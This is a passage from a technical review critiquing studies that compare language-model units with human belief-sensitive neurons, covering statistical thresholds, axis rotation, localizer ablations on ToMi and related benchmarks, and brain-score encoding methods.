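| Smaller models, average of best layers | 0.6% | 5% |

### How many units would pass by chance

At a threshold of 0.05, about 50 of every 1,000 units unrelated to beliefs should appear responsive by chance. The larger models averaged 39 per 1,000, which, taken at face value, is no better than chance. The best layer of Falcon-40b had 63. Jamali and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.025 for the patients, to allow for two comparisons, and found about nine times as many responsive neurons as chance would produce.

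But the face value is probably unfair to the researchers. The 5% figure assumes that the true-belief and false-belief stories are independent samples, and these stories came in matched pairs. Much of a unit's variation will depend on whether a story is about apples or wallets, which affects both versions of a story equally. The test treats that variation as noise, although it cancels out when the two groups are compared. If $\rho$ is the correlation between a unit's values in the two versions, the share of units that pass by chance is roughly

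$$2\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 5% when $\rho = 0$, but only 0.6% when $\rho = 0.5$, and almost nothing when $\rho = 0.8$. The paired stories are similar and the questions are identical, so the correlation may well be high. In that case, 3.9% would be far more than chance produces on average.

Even so, the average isn't enough to judge a single layer. Units in a layer are correlated, so a chance difference between the two sets of stories can put hundreds of them over the threshold at once. Most layers might then have no responsive units while a few have several percent. The researchers could have measured this by randomly swapping the labels "true" and "false" within pairs, repeating the whole analysis many times, and counting how often at least one layer reached 6.3%. They don't describe this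 test or any correction for the number of units tested.

### The best layer

Reporting each model's best layer inflates the result. Suppose the share of responsive units varied randomly between layers, with an average of 3% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The best of 40 independent layers would then show about 6.2% by chance alone. Real layers aren't independent, so the inflation would be smaller. It would still tend to grow with the number of layers, and larger models usually have more.

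This seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0.6% and 3.9%. Additional training might explain some of it. Developers had further trained all five of the larger Falcon and LLaMA models on material such as conversations or worked reasoning, but only one of the five smaller ones. The researchers also report that models with more responsive units did better on false beliefs, but the exponent of the curve they fitted is uncertain, at 6.1 give or take 4.4.

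Jamali, Williams and Cai also see a likeness to the brain in the location of the responsive units. Almost none were near the input, and most were in a run of neighbouring middle and upper layers, much as the brain's visual areas contribute little to mental-state reasoning and the regions that contribute most are closely connected. The experiment's design explains why so few were near the input. Activity there at the question depends on the question's words, which are the same in both versions, so units have no difference to respond to until attention has brought in information from the story. Neighbouring layers resemble each other because each layer adds to the numbers it receives instead of replacing them. Any feature of the story that affects the question would probably produce a similar pattern.

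### What scrambling the words removes

As a control, the researchers shuffled the words of each story but left the question intact. This significantly reduced the share of responsive units in the larger models (p = 0.002). The result rules out units that respond to "unaware" or "see" wherever the word appears, because the shuffled stories contain the same words.

But shuffling the words of a story hides what happened in it, so the control also removes every other difference between the two versions. In another pair, Charles leaves his wallet on a shop counter. The wallet falls to the floor in the false-belief version, and nobody touches it in the true-belief version. A unit that responds to whether something moved would respond differently to these two versions, and would stop doing so once the words were shuffled. In a third pair, Mary puts either fish or jewellery into a jewellery box,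 so a unit that responds to odd contents would show the same pattern.

Ned's story is better designed, since the apple falls in both versions. If the responsive units also separated true from false beliefs in pairs of versions like these, movement couldn't be the explanation. The researchers don't report results for such pairs separately. They also don't report testing the units on the stories about outdated photographs used with the patients, which helped rule out movement as an explanation for the neurons' responses.

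### Knowing that Ned is wrong and knowing what he thinks

The researchers also trained a classifier on all the units in a layer. It distinguished true-belief from false-belief stories with an average accuracy of 75% in the larger models and 67% in the smaller ones. Accuracy was highest for Falcon-40b, at 81%. With shuffled stories, the average was 55%. The researchers always put both versions of a story together in either the training data or the test data, so the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising a story it had already seen. This is better evidence than the count of units because it doesn't depend on a significance threshold.

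The researchers describe this as decoding other people's beliefs, but the classifier only identifies whether a belief is true or false. A model has to answer with the place where Ned thinks the apple is, which here is "tree". If Ned wrongly thought the apple was on the ground, his belief would also be false, but the right answer would be "ground".

When a story has only two places, a model could work out where Ned thinks the apple is from a signal for whether his belief is true or false. If the apple is on the ground and Ned is wrong about it, he must think it is on the tree. A story with three places would test this. Suppose the apple falls from the tree and someone then puts it in a basket. Ned will think the apple is on the tree if he missed both events and on the ground if he missed only the second, and he is wrong in both cases.

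Decoding can't establish a causal relationship between the units and the models' performance, though the researchers say they used the classifier to look for one. For example, the smaller models generally did no better than guessing on false beliefs, yet the classifier could still tell their true-belief trials from their false-belief trials two-thirds of the time. In Falcon-40b, the responsive units differed more between the two kinds of story on trials the classifier got right (0.60 standard deviations) than on those it got wrong (0.25). The researchers take this as a sign that the units predict performance, but the performance in question is the classifier's, which naturally improves when its inputs differ more. In the equivalent comparison for the patients, the researchers compared questions the patients themselves had answered correctly with those they had answered incorrectly.

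### Units depend on a choice of axes

The activity passed from one layer to the next is a list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that these axes can be rotated without changing anything the model does. Let $x$ be the activity, $W$ the weights with which the next part of the model reads it, and $Q$ a rotation, so that $QQ^{\top}$ leaves everything unchanged. If every part that writes to the list applies $Q$ and every part that reads from it applies $Q^{\top}$, then

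$$(xQ)(Q^{\top}W) = xW.$$

The normalisation step between layers doesn't interfere, because it rescales the list by its vector length, which a rotation doesn't change. Some models use a slightly different normalisation, and Ashkboos and colleagues show how to convert them before the rotation without changing their output.

Suppose that false beliefs raise one unit's activation by 1 and leave another's unchanged. After a 45-degree rotation, the same difference is spread over both units, at about 0.71 each. Spread evenly over 1,000 units, it would be about 0.03 each, and perhaps none would pass the test. The number of "belief units" would go from one to two or to zero, while every answer stayed the same. The classifier's accuracy wouldn't change either, because rotation doesn't affect the version the researchers used.

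A neuron is a cell that sends its own spikes to other cells, so no relabelling can replace it with a mixture of 70% of one cell and 30% of another.

The researchers' best reply is that training might favour the existing axes even though the mathematics doesn't require it. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) cites evidence that some axes develop unusual statistics during training, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm whose updates depend on the choice of axes. In image networks, *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that the units of separately trained networks match better than they would if the axes were arbitrary. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two sufficiently minimal networks that solve a sufficiently hard task must match unit by unit if their adjacent layers match up to a linear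 mapping, but a general-purpose language model may not meet those conditions.

The most direct evidence from language models favours the objection. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small member of one of the four families in the 2023 study. The axes of any two copies differed by what looked like a random rotation. A tool that described one copy's activity well failed completely on another, but after a single rotation it explained 85% to 99% of the variance. If larger models behave the same way, the share of responsive units gives some indication of how strongly a layer separates true from false beliefs overall, but it doesn't identify units that specialise in beliefs.

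One way to avoid the problem is to test the units inside the MLP blocks, because each unit passes through its own nonlinear step, which fixes the choice of axes.

### Evidence that would support a shared mechanism

The 2023 study had most of the materials for an interchange intervention. Researchers could take a model that reliably answers both versions of Ned's story and copy the responsive units' values from the version in which he leaves into the version in which he watches. Only the answer about his belief should change, from "ground" to "tree", and copying the same number of randomly chosen units should not have this effect.

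That would establish what the units do in the model, but a shared mechanism would also require the neurons to carry the same information at the same stage of the reasoning. Both studies mainly analysed activity during the question, and the model study averaged activity over the question's words, which discards the order in which it changed. Researchers would also have to track activity in both systems during the story.

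### Later comparisons

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between units and belief-sensitive neurons while intervening on the model. The closest studies make different comparisons. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) disturbed selected units and measured how well the models still matched people's choices, rather than neural recordings, on questions about everyday causes and effects. Units that encoded the specific content of a scenario contributed more to the match than units that encoded abstract structure. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) used ablation to test whether models handle mental states and implied meanings with the same components, and describes its evidence that they do as suggestive. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares sets of units with entire brain networks across 46 tasks, including social reasoning.

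Members of the Boston group have returned to recording single neurons, this time to study speech. In *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models*, Cai, Kfir and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons across the frontal and temporal lobes while people spoke, and used language models to work out which features of language the cells respond to. A summary on the hospital's MGRI Blog, *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech*, adds that neurons and models process language in similar ways. That claim is about language and does not settle the question about beliefs.

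The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* finds that models match people's behaviour on static tests of mental-state reasoning, but that there is limited evidence of a match in representations or mechanisms. Researchers could improve on the 2023 comparison without further surgery, because Jamali and colleagues offer the patients' recordings on reasonable request. Some open models also now answer false-belief questions far more reliably than the 16 in the original study.

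## Selecting model units with a brain-imaging test and disabling them

In the 2023 comparison, researchers looked for units that respond differently to true and false beliefs, but they didn't disable those units to see whether the models relied on them. In later studies, researchers have disabled units chosen with the brain-imaging localizer that contrasts stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. The localizer finds the mentalizing network in people, so it might find something comparable in a model.

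### The procedure

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave models the ten belief stories and ten control stories about photographs that neuroscientists use. In one belief story, a family leaves a game at 3–3 because of rain, and while they are on the subway the rain stops and the game ends 5–3. In one control story, books from the early 1900s describe a thriving economy that later collapses. Each story comes with a true-or-false question and its answer, so the model only has to read the text, whereas a person in a scanner has to work out the answer.

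The procedure has five steps:

1. Run each story through the model, record every unit's activity at the output of every layer, and average it over all the tokens. This gives one number per unit per story.
2. For each unit, calculate a t-value that compares the ten numbers from belief stories with the ten from photograph stories.
3. Rank the units by t-value and select the top 1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 4,096 units, that is 1,310 units out of 131,072.
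4. Set those units to zero and test the model on new questions about beliefs.
5. Do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen units. Disabling any 1% of a model may do some harm, so what matters is the additional damage from the selected units.

The t-value is

$$t = \frac{\bar a_{\text{belief}} - \bar a_{\text{photo}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{belief}}/n + s^2_{\text{photo}}/n}},$$

where $\bar a$ is the unit's average activity for one kind of story, $s^2$ is the variance of that activity, and $n$ is 10. A unit can have a high t-value even if the difference is tiny, as long as it is reliable.

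Ranking units always produces a top 1%, even if none of them are related to beliefs. In that case, about 1,310 units in Llama-3.1-8B would still have t-values above 2.55 by chance. The selection therefore proves little until the researchers disable the units.

### Disabling language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues first used a localizer for the language network, with 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words. They used it to find language-selective units in 18 models, then disabled those units in ten of the models. Disabling the top 1% lowered the average score on three sets of language tests from 73 to 45, while disabling random units lowered it to 71. Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but without its language-selective units it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

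Disabling these units impaired more than language. As AlKhamissi and colleagues point out, a model that can't understand its input can't do any task presented in words. Unlike people with severe aphasia, a text-only model can't take tests without words. So the experiment shows that the models need these units, but not that their language processing is separate from their reasoning, as it seems to be in people.

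### Disabling belief units

The results for beliefs were much weaker. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested ten models trained to follow instructions on 620 questions from ToMi, a collection of automatically generated stories in which someone moves an object. In 231 of the questions, a character misses the move and so has a false belief. The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows accuracy before and after they disabled 1% of units. The results for randomly chosen units are averages over three draws.

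| Model | True beliefs, intact model | False beliefs, intact model | False beliefs, selected units disabled | False beliefs, random units disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 81% | 65% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 79% | 64% | 70% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 66% | 79% | 63% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | 68% | 64% | 49% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59% | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 98% | 94% | 92% |
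| Phi-3.5-mini | 86% | 51% | 18% | 18% |
| Falcon-7B | 46% | 50% | 50% | 53% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80% | 24% | 21% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93% | 10% | 10% | 17% |

AlKhamissi and colleagues count the first four models as having specialized units. Disabling those units lowered the models' accuracy on false beliefs by 14 to 16 percentage points, while disabling random units lowered it by 4 to 10.

Several of the other models couldn't do the task to begin with. Llama-3.2-3B almost always named the object's current location, which is right for true beliefs and wrong for false ones. Qwen2.5-7B had the opposite tendency. Only five models scored clearly above 50% on both kinds of question, including all four with specialized units. The localizer therefore did better among models that could do the task than "four out of ten" suggests.

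Even in those four models, it isn't clear what the ablation removed. Accuracy on true beliefs hardly changed, as we would expect if the models could no longer track beliefs and gave the object's real location instead. But a shift towards naming the most recently mentioned place would produce the same result. Such a shift can happen easily, as when disabling random units in Phi-3.5-mini lowered its accuracy to 18% on false beliefs and raised it to 97% on true ones. Asking where the object was at the start of the story would help separate the two explanations, because the answer is the same as for a false belief but doesn't involve anyone's mind. A model that also failed that question would have lost something more general than belief tracking.

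### A broader test with the same ten stories

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tried the method on more and larger models. They used 11 language models and five vision-language models, which also take images, ranging from 3 billion to 90 billion parameters. They kept the ten stories per condition but increased the number of random draws to 15. Besides ToMi, they used two harder sets of false-belief questions: OpenToM, which has longer stories, and FanToM, which consists of conversations that characters join and leave.

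Disabling the selected units did not reduce performance significantly more than disabling control units on any of the three benchmarks. These results come from the 11 language models, since the researchers tested the vision-language models on mathematical problems with pictures.

They also selected units with an arithmetic localizer, which contrasts sums using numbers between 100 and 200 with sums using numbers up to 20. In people, such contrasts find the multiple-demand network, a set of brain regions that become more active as many kinds of task get harder. Disabling the arithmetic units reduced accuracy on all three belief benchmarks more than disabling the belief units did, so the belief localizer missed units that matter more for belief questions than the ones it selected. The arithmetic units may be useful for difficult questions in general, so this result doesn't show that the models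 use arithmetic to reason about beliefs.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Of the four models with specialized units in the first study, only Llama-3.1-8B is also in the second. Jamaa and colleagues compared averages across models, and the same comparison in the first study gives a similar result. Across the first study's ten models, accuracy on false beliefs averaged 51% with the selected units disabled and 54% with random units disabled, a difference that is not significant in a paired test ($t \approx 0.7$).

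Qwen2.5-3B is largely responsible. Disabling random units reduced its accuracy from 82% to 47%, perhaps because one of the three draws included a few essential units. Leaving this model out would increase the average difference to almost seven points. Part of that difference would still be misleading, because disabling random units in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-3B raised scores that had started far below 50%. Three random draws are too few, since one unlucky draw can change the conclusion.

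### A larger localizer, and a question about pragmatics

For *On Emergent Social World Models*, Polina Tsvilodub, Jennifer Hu, Michael Franke and others created a localizer with 1,400 items instead of 20. They wanted to know whether models use the same units for mental-state reasoning and for pragmatics (working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony). In people, the two seem to rely on overlapping brain regions.

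The researchers had GPT-5 write 100 items for each condition, based on materials from brain-imaging studies. Besides false beliefs, the items cover communication, moral responsibility and economic games. In one game, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes the offer he sees to one euro, and he rejects it. The belief question is what Ben thinks happened, and the control question is how much money he will have. The story is the same in both conditions, so its wording can't explain a difference in activity.

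Across 48 models, accuracy on mental-state tasks correlated with accuracy on pragmatic tasks ($r = 0.68$). The researchers then disabled units in 20 of these models, considering only tasks on which each model had scored above chance. They selected units whose activation differed significantly between conditions in either direction, up to 1% of the model's units. As a control, they disabled the same number of units with the smallest differences. The table shows their estimates, averaged over all models and eight versions of the localizer, and its first five rows concern the effect of disabling the selected units.

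| Effect | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drop on mental-state tasks | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Additional drop on mental-state tasks, compared with control units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Drop on pragmatic tasks | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Additional drop on pragmatic tasks, compared with control units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Drop on two general language benchmarks | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
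| Difference between the drops on pragmatic tasks and language benchmarks | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

The selected units therefore matter more than the control units for both mental-state reasoning and pragmatics, but the additional damage from disabling them is small. The estimates appear to be in log-odds, the usual scale for this kind of regression. If so, 0.06 is at most about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. Disabling the control units seems to have caused about three-quarters as much damage as disabling the selected units.

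The results also don't establish that the selected units matter more for pragmatics than for language in general. The researchers predicted that they would, but the interval in the last row includes zero. The researchers also predicted no drop on the language benchmarks and count that prediction as supported, but the interval is so wide that the drop could be as large as the one on mental-state tasks.

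Only some versions of the localizer, mainly those based on false beliefs and economic games, did better than the controls. The version based on communication didn't, which is surprising in a study of pragmatics. Disabling the units selected by the successful versions harmed entity tracking (keeping track of which object is where) about as much as it harmed the social tasks. This fits the lookback account, in which models track beliefs with a general method for retrieving information from a text.

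*On Emergent Social World Models* cautions that nobody has tested the new items in a brain scanner, so the results don't directly support claims that models are organized like the human brain.

### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in several ways that could affect whether the localizer seems to work.

| | AlKhamissi and colleagues | Jamaa and colleagues | *On Emergent Social World Models* |
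|---|---|---|---|
| Items per condition | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Activity used | Average over all tokens | Average over all tokens | Last token before the answer |
| Units selected | Highest t-values | Highest t-values | Largest significant differences in either direction |
| Control units | Random, 3 draws | Random, 15 draws; lowest t-values | Smallest differences |
| Scoring | Probability of each answer | Letter that the model generates | Probability of each answer |

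Ten stories per condition is a small sample for choosing among 131,072 units, though it may be enough for a brain scan, where each measurement combines many neurons and researchers know roughly where to look. With ten items per condition, the difference between a unit's two averages has a standard error of about 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 with 100 items. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the belief units were more scattered across layers than the language units, and suggest that the small number of stories may be why.

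Selecting only the highest t-values is also hard to justify. A unit whose activity reliably falls during belief stories carries as much information as one whose activity rises. At the output of a layer, whether activity rises or falls is arbitrary, since a rotation can reverse it without changing the model's answers. The lowest t-values are the most negative, so they belong to units that responded much more strongly to photographs than to beliefs. The units least affected by the contrast have t-values near zero. Jamaa and colleagues nevertheless describe the units with the lowest t-values as the least involved in the task and were surprised that disabling them did damage.

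The scoring method could also affect the results. To generate the right letter, a model has to match its answer to a labelled option, so an ablation that disrupts this step will lower the score even if the model still tracks beliefs. Comparing the probabilities of the two answers avoids this problem but can hide serious damage, because one answer always has the higher probability, even when the model would write nonsense. Neither study scored the same ablation both ways.

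### Strong activity isn't the same as importance

A more basic problem is that the localizer and the ablation measure different things. Let $z$ be a unit's activity during a belief story, $z'$ its activity during a matched control story, and $g$ the amount by which the model's preference for the right answer changes for each small increase in that activity. For small changes, the effects of two possible interventions are roughly

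$$\text{replacing } z \text{ with } z': \quad (z' - z)\,g \qquad\qquad \text{setting } z \text{ to zero}: \quad -z\,g.$$

The localizer tests whether $z$ and $z'$ differ reliably but does not measure $g$, so a unit whose activity differs greatly between conditions may have no effect on the answer. Setting a unit to zero also removes all of its activity, including the part unrelated to beliefs. If a unit's activity is 20 in both conditions, the localizer will not select it, but setting it to zero may do far more damage than disabling a unit that goes from 0.1 to 0.3. This could explain why disabling control units often does so much harm.

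*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids much of this problem by ranking units by the difference in activity multiplied by $g$. The researchers used pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as how someone feels after a colleague either takes credit for their work or helps with a flat tyre. They selected units inside the MLP blocks, where the choice of axes isn't arbitrary, and replaced each unit's activity with its value from the other question in the pair.

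In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, replacing the top 0.1% of units for one social task reduced accuracy on other social tasks by an average of 7.9 percentage points, and on non-social tasks by 2.0 points. Replacing units for a language task had an even more selective effect, reducing accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 points but on reasoning tasks by less than 0.5. By contrast, removing AlKhamissi and colleagues' language-selective units left models unable to process text. Whether a model's "language units" are separate from its reasoning therefore depends heavily on how researchers choose and disable them.

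The social result is evidence of specialization, but only two of the nine social tasks concern beliefs or goals. The others cover topics such as emotions, relationships and moral judgements. Of the four domains tested, the social domain also showed the smallest effect when its own units were disabled. The researchers assigned many tasks to a brain network based on what that network is thought to do, without scans of people doing those tasks.

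### What a valid test needs

Before disabling anything, researchers should check that the model answers well above chance on both true and false beliefs, including when the order of the locations changes. The localizer should use many stories that differ between the two conditions only in what the question requires. Units selected with half of the stories should also respond differently to the two conditions in the other half. *On Emergent Social World Models* similarly selected units with 90% of its items and tested them on the rest. Most versions of the localizer passed in at least eight of ten splits.

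The control units should come from the same layers as the selected units and have similar overall activity. Researchers should draw enough random sets of them to show how much the damage varies. They should also disable units selected for other tasks, such as arithmetic or entity tracking. Disabling the belief units should hurt performance on belief questions more than disabling those other units does, and hurt performance on other questions less. Replacing a unit's activity with its value from a matched story is usually more informative than setting it to zero, because it preserves the activity the two stories share.

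A successful result would show that the model depends on certain units particularly for answering questions about beliefs. To compare these units with the brain's mentalizing network, researchers would also have to show that the two respond similarly to the same new stories, including some that separate beliefs from other kinds of outdated information.

### Why a failed localizer doesn't rule out a mechanism

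The localizer subtracts activity during photograph stories from activity during belief stories. If a model uses the same mechanism for both, the subtraction removes the signal the researchers are looking for. This may well happen, since Steele and colleagues report that models use a shared router for beliefs and depictions.

A mechanism may also lie in directions that combine many units, none of which differs enough to reach the top 1%. It may act only at the end of the question, so averaging over a whole story hides it. Or other parts of the model may compensate when researchers disable the selected units.

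Two comparisons suggest that such failures occur. Jamaa and colleagues found no special role for the belief units across a group of models that included Llama-3.1-70B and two large versions of Qwen2.5. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* found separable units for social reasoning in the same three models, although it used different tasks. In the second comparison, disabling the localizer's units in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B did no more damage than disabling random ones. But when Steele and colleagues deleted the router's directions in the base version, it no longer answered any questions about beliefs correctly.

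## Measuring how well model activity predicts brain activity

The localizer experiments examined only the models' internals. To test whether a model resembles the mentalizing network, researchers also have to compare its activity with recordings from people who read or hear the same text. They usually compute a brain score, which measures how well the model's activity predicts recordings that were not used to fit the prediction. Nearly all work on brain scores for language models concerns how people process language, so researchers know most about the method and its problems in that area.

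### From a sentence to a score

The prediction comes from an encoding model. Suppose people in a scanner read a few hundred sentences. A researcher then takes these steps:

1. Run the same sentences through the language model, record every unit in one layer, and combine the values for each sentence's words into one list of numbers.
2. Set some sentences aside. With the rest, find the weighted sum of units that best reproduces the response of one voxel, the small cube that is the scanner's unit of measurement.
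3. Use the same weights to predict the voxel's response to the sentences set aside.
4. Correlate the predictions with the recordings.
5. Divide the correlation by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could reach with such noisy recordings.
6. Repeat for every voxel and average the results, then do the same for every layer. Most researchers report the best layer.

Step 2 usually uses ridge regression. If $X$ has one row per sentence and one column per unit, and $y$ holds the voxel's responses, the weights are

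$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \lVert y - X\beta\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalizes large weights. The penalty matters because a layer often has more units than the experiment has sentences. GPT2-XL, the model in many of these studies, has 1,600 units per layer, while one common experiment has 384 sentences. Without a penalty, the regression could reproduce every training response exactly, including the noise. Researchers choose $\lambda$ by testing several values on part of the training data.

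The score for the voxel is then

$$\text{score} = \frac{r}{c}, \qquad r = \operatorname{corr}(X_{\text{test}}\hat\beta,\; y_{\text{test}}),$$

where $c$ is the noise ceiling. One way to estimate $c$ is to record the response to the same sentences twice. If the two recordings correlate at $\rho$, a perfect model of the underlying response would correlate with either of them at about $\sqrt{\rho}$. Other researchers use the agreement between different people, which gives a ceiling only for the part of the response that people share.

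In a hypothetical example, two recordings correlate at 0.09, so the ceiling is the square root of that, 0.30. The language model's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.12, and dividing by the ceiling gives a normalized score of 0.40. But a baseline that contains only each sentence's length and position in the text reaches 0.10, or 0.33 after normalization, which leaves 0.07 of the normalized score for everything else the language model represents.

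Even this 0.07 difference is hard to interpret. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, so the model's score of 0.40 means it explains 16% of the explainable variance, while the baseline's 0.33 means it explains 11%. The model adds about 5% if it captures everything the baseline does, but the full 16% if the two capture unrelated parts of the response. Subtracting one score from the other can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to fit the model and the baseline together.

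### Comparing similarities instead of fitting weights

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no fitted weights. If $x_i$ is the model's activity for sentence $i$ and $y_i$ is the brain's, a common version is

$$D^X_{ij} = 1 - \operatorname{corr}(x_i, x_j), \qquad \text{RSA} = \operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\!\left(D^X_{ij},\, D^Y_{ij}\right).$$

The score is high if pairs of sentences that are far apart in the model are also far apart in the brain. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does something similar. After shifting every column of $X$ and $Y$ to an average of zero, its linear version is

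$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It equals 1 when the two arrangements are the same apart from a rotation and a change of scale.

An encoding model can give a weight near zero to any feature that the brain lacks, whereas such features lower a network's CKA and RSA scores. But CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activity varies most, so it can miss a small but important mechanism. Steele and colleagues' router occupied eight directions among thousands. If activity varies little along those eight, deleting them would hardly change a CKA score, even though the deletion destroyed the network's answers about beliefs.

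*Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows that confounds in the images can also produce a high RSA score between two systems that classify objects in qualitatively different ways. For example, one system might sort animals by shape and another by skin texture. If animals with similar shapes also have similar textures, both systems will place the same pictures close together. Stories about beliefs could have the same problem if the false-belief stories contain more movement than the others.

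### The study that made brain scores popular

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings, all from the language network. In the first, people in a scanner read short passages one sentence at a time. In the second, patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain read separate sentences word by word. In the third, people in a scanner listened to stories about five minutes long.

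GPT2-XL predicted brain activity best overall, reaching close to 100% of the noise ceiling for the passages and the separate sentences, and 32% for the stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to have higher brain scores ($r = 0.44$), while performance on other language tasks didn't predict brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the human language system is optimized for prediction as a way of extracting meaning. Even untrained models, with random parameters, scored well above chance, which they took as a sign that the architecture contributes to the match.

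The ceilings were 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the separate sentences and 0.20 for the stories. A model that scores 100% on the passages therefore has a raw correlation of about 0.32 and explains roughly a tenth of the variance in the recordings. A model that scores 100% on the separate sentences explains about 3%. A low ceiling is not a flaw in the model, but dividing by 0.17 multiplies any error in the raw correlation by almost six.

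### When the test sentences come from the training passages

Schrimpf and colleagues chose their test sentences at random, so sentences from one passage could end up in both the training and the test data. Brain recordings change slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so neighbouring sentences have similar recordings regardless of their content. A model can then predict the response to the third sentence of a passage if the responses to the second and fourth were in its training data.

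In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) tested how well this shortcut alone predicts brain activity. They built a baseline that gives each passage its own pattern of numbers and neighbouring sentences within a passage similar patterns, with no information about the words. When test sentences were chosen at random, this baseline predicted brain activity for the passages better than GPT2-XL did.

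*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), the expanded, peer-reviewed version of this work, tested the baseline on all three sets of recordings. GPT2-XL never predicted significantly more than the baseline. The baseline accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the passages, over 50% in the separate sentences and nearly 100% in the stories. When the researchers held out whole passages, sentences or stories instead, the baseline's score necessarily fell to zero, while GPT2-XL's scores fell but stayed above zero.

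Changing the test data also changed which layers of the model looked most like the brain. For the passages, early and late layers scored best when the test sentences were chosen at random, and middle layers scored best when whole passages were held out. Across layers, the two sets of scores had a strong negative correlation (between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the words of a sentence). A researcher who used random test sentences to locate a model's brain-like processing would therefore have picked the layers that scored lowest with whole passages held out.

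Schrimpf and colleagues also found that models that read only from left to right, such as GPT2-XL, scored higher than models that also use later words. They had represented each sentence in a passage by the activity at its last token, which suits some kinds of model better than others. When Hadidi and colleagues used the best method for each model and held out contiguous data, left-to-right transformers no longer consistently scored higher than models that use later words, nor did they consistently score higher than recurrent networks, an older design. But models that take context into account still scored higher than fixed word vectors on all three sets of recordings.

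The faulty splits affect a limited group of studies. According to a review in *Open reviews* (2025), the error undermines certain results from one line of papers, and Hadidi and colleagues say most studies predicting brain activity from language models hold out contiguous data.

### What simple features can predict

Feghhi and colleagues also asked how much of GPT2-XL's score remains unexplained once simple features have had their chance. They held out whole passages and measured performance as

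$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the model}}{\text{squared error of always predicting the training average}}.$$

If $S$ is a set of simple features, the share of GPT2-XL's performance that those features account for is

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{S+\text{GPT2-XL}} - R^2_{S}}{R^2_{\text{GPT2-XL}}}.$$

The numerator is what GPT2-XL adds to a regression that already includes the simple features. If GPT2-XL adds nothing, $\Omega$ is 100%. The passages came from two experiments, which the researchers analysed separately.

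| Features in the baseline | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Also a fixed vector for each content word | 81% | 90% |
| Also vectors for the sense in which the word is used | 86% | 93% |
| Also a representation of sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

For an untrained GPT2-XL, length and position alone accounted for 98% and 100%. Feghhi and colleagues also explained how a network with random parameters represents sentence length. The nonlinear step in its first layer turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, so summing the outputs over all the words in a sentence gives longer sentences larger totals. The network's score is therefore not evidence that its architecture processes language as the brain does.

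The trained model's match to the brain's response to word meanings is a real similarity, because any system that understands language has to represent word meaning, which therefore isn't a nuisance like sentence length and position. But the match isn't evidence that the model and the brain combine words into sentences in the same way, which is what researchers usually hope to learn from a language model with 48 layers. The datasets are also small, with nine and six participants in the two passage experiments, and Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between simple and complex features may be much larger in datasets with more recordings per person.

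Some later results support the scores themselves. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* finds that correlations between models and brain scans remain when researchers reduce the number of dimensions or use other measures of similarity. It also finds that the correlations are specific to models trained on human language, which would be surprising if they reflected only the flexibility of the regression. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that models predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But the brain scores followed a different pattern across layers from both word predictability and the degree of information compression. The paper concludes that the match is more robust, but less informative about shared computation,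 than researchers had thought.

### Picking out the right model from a list

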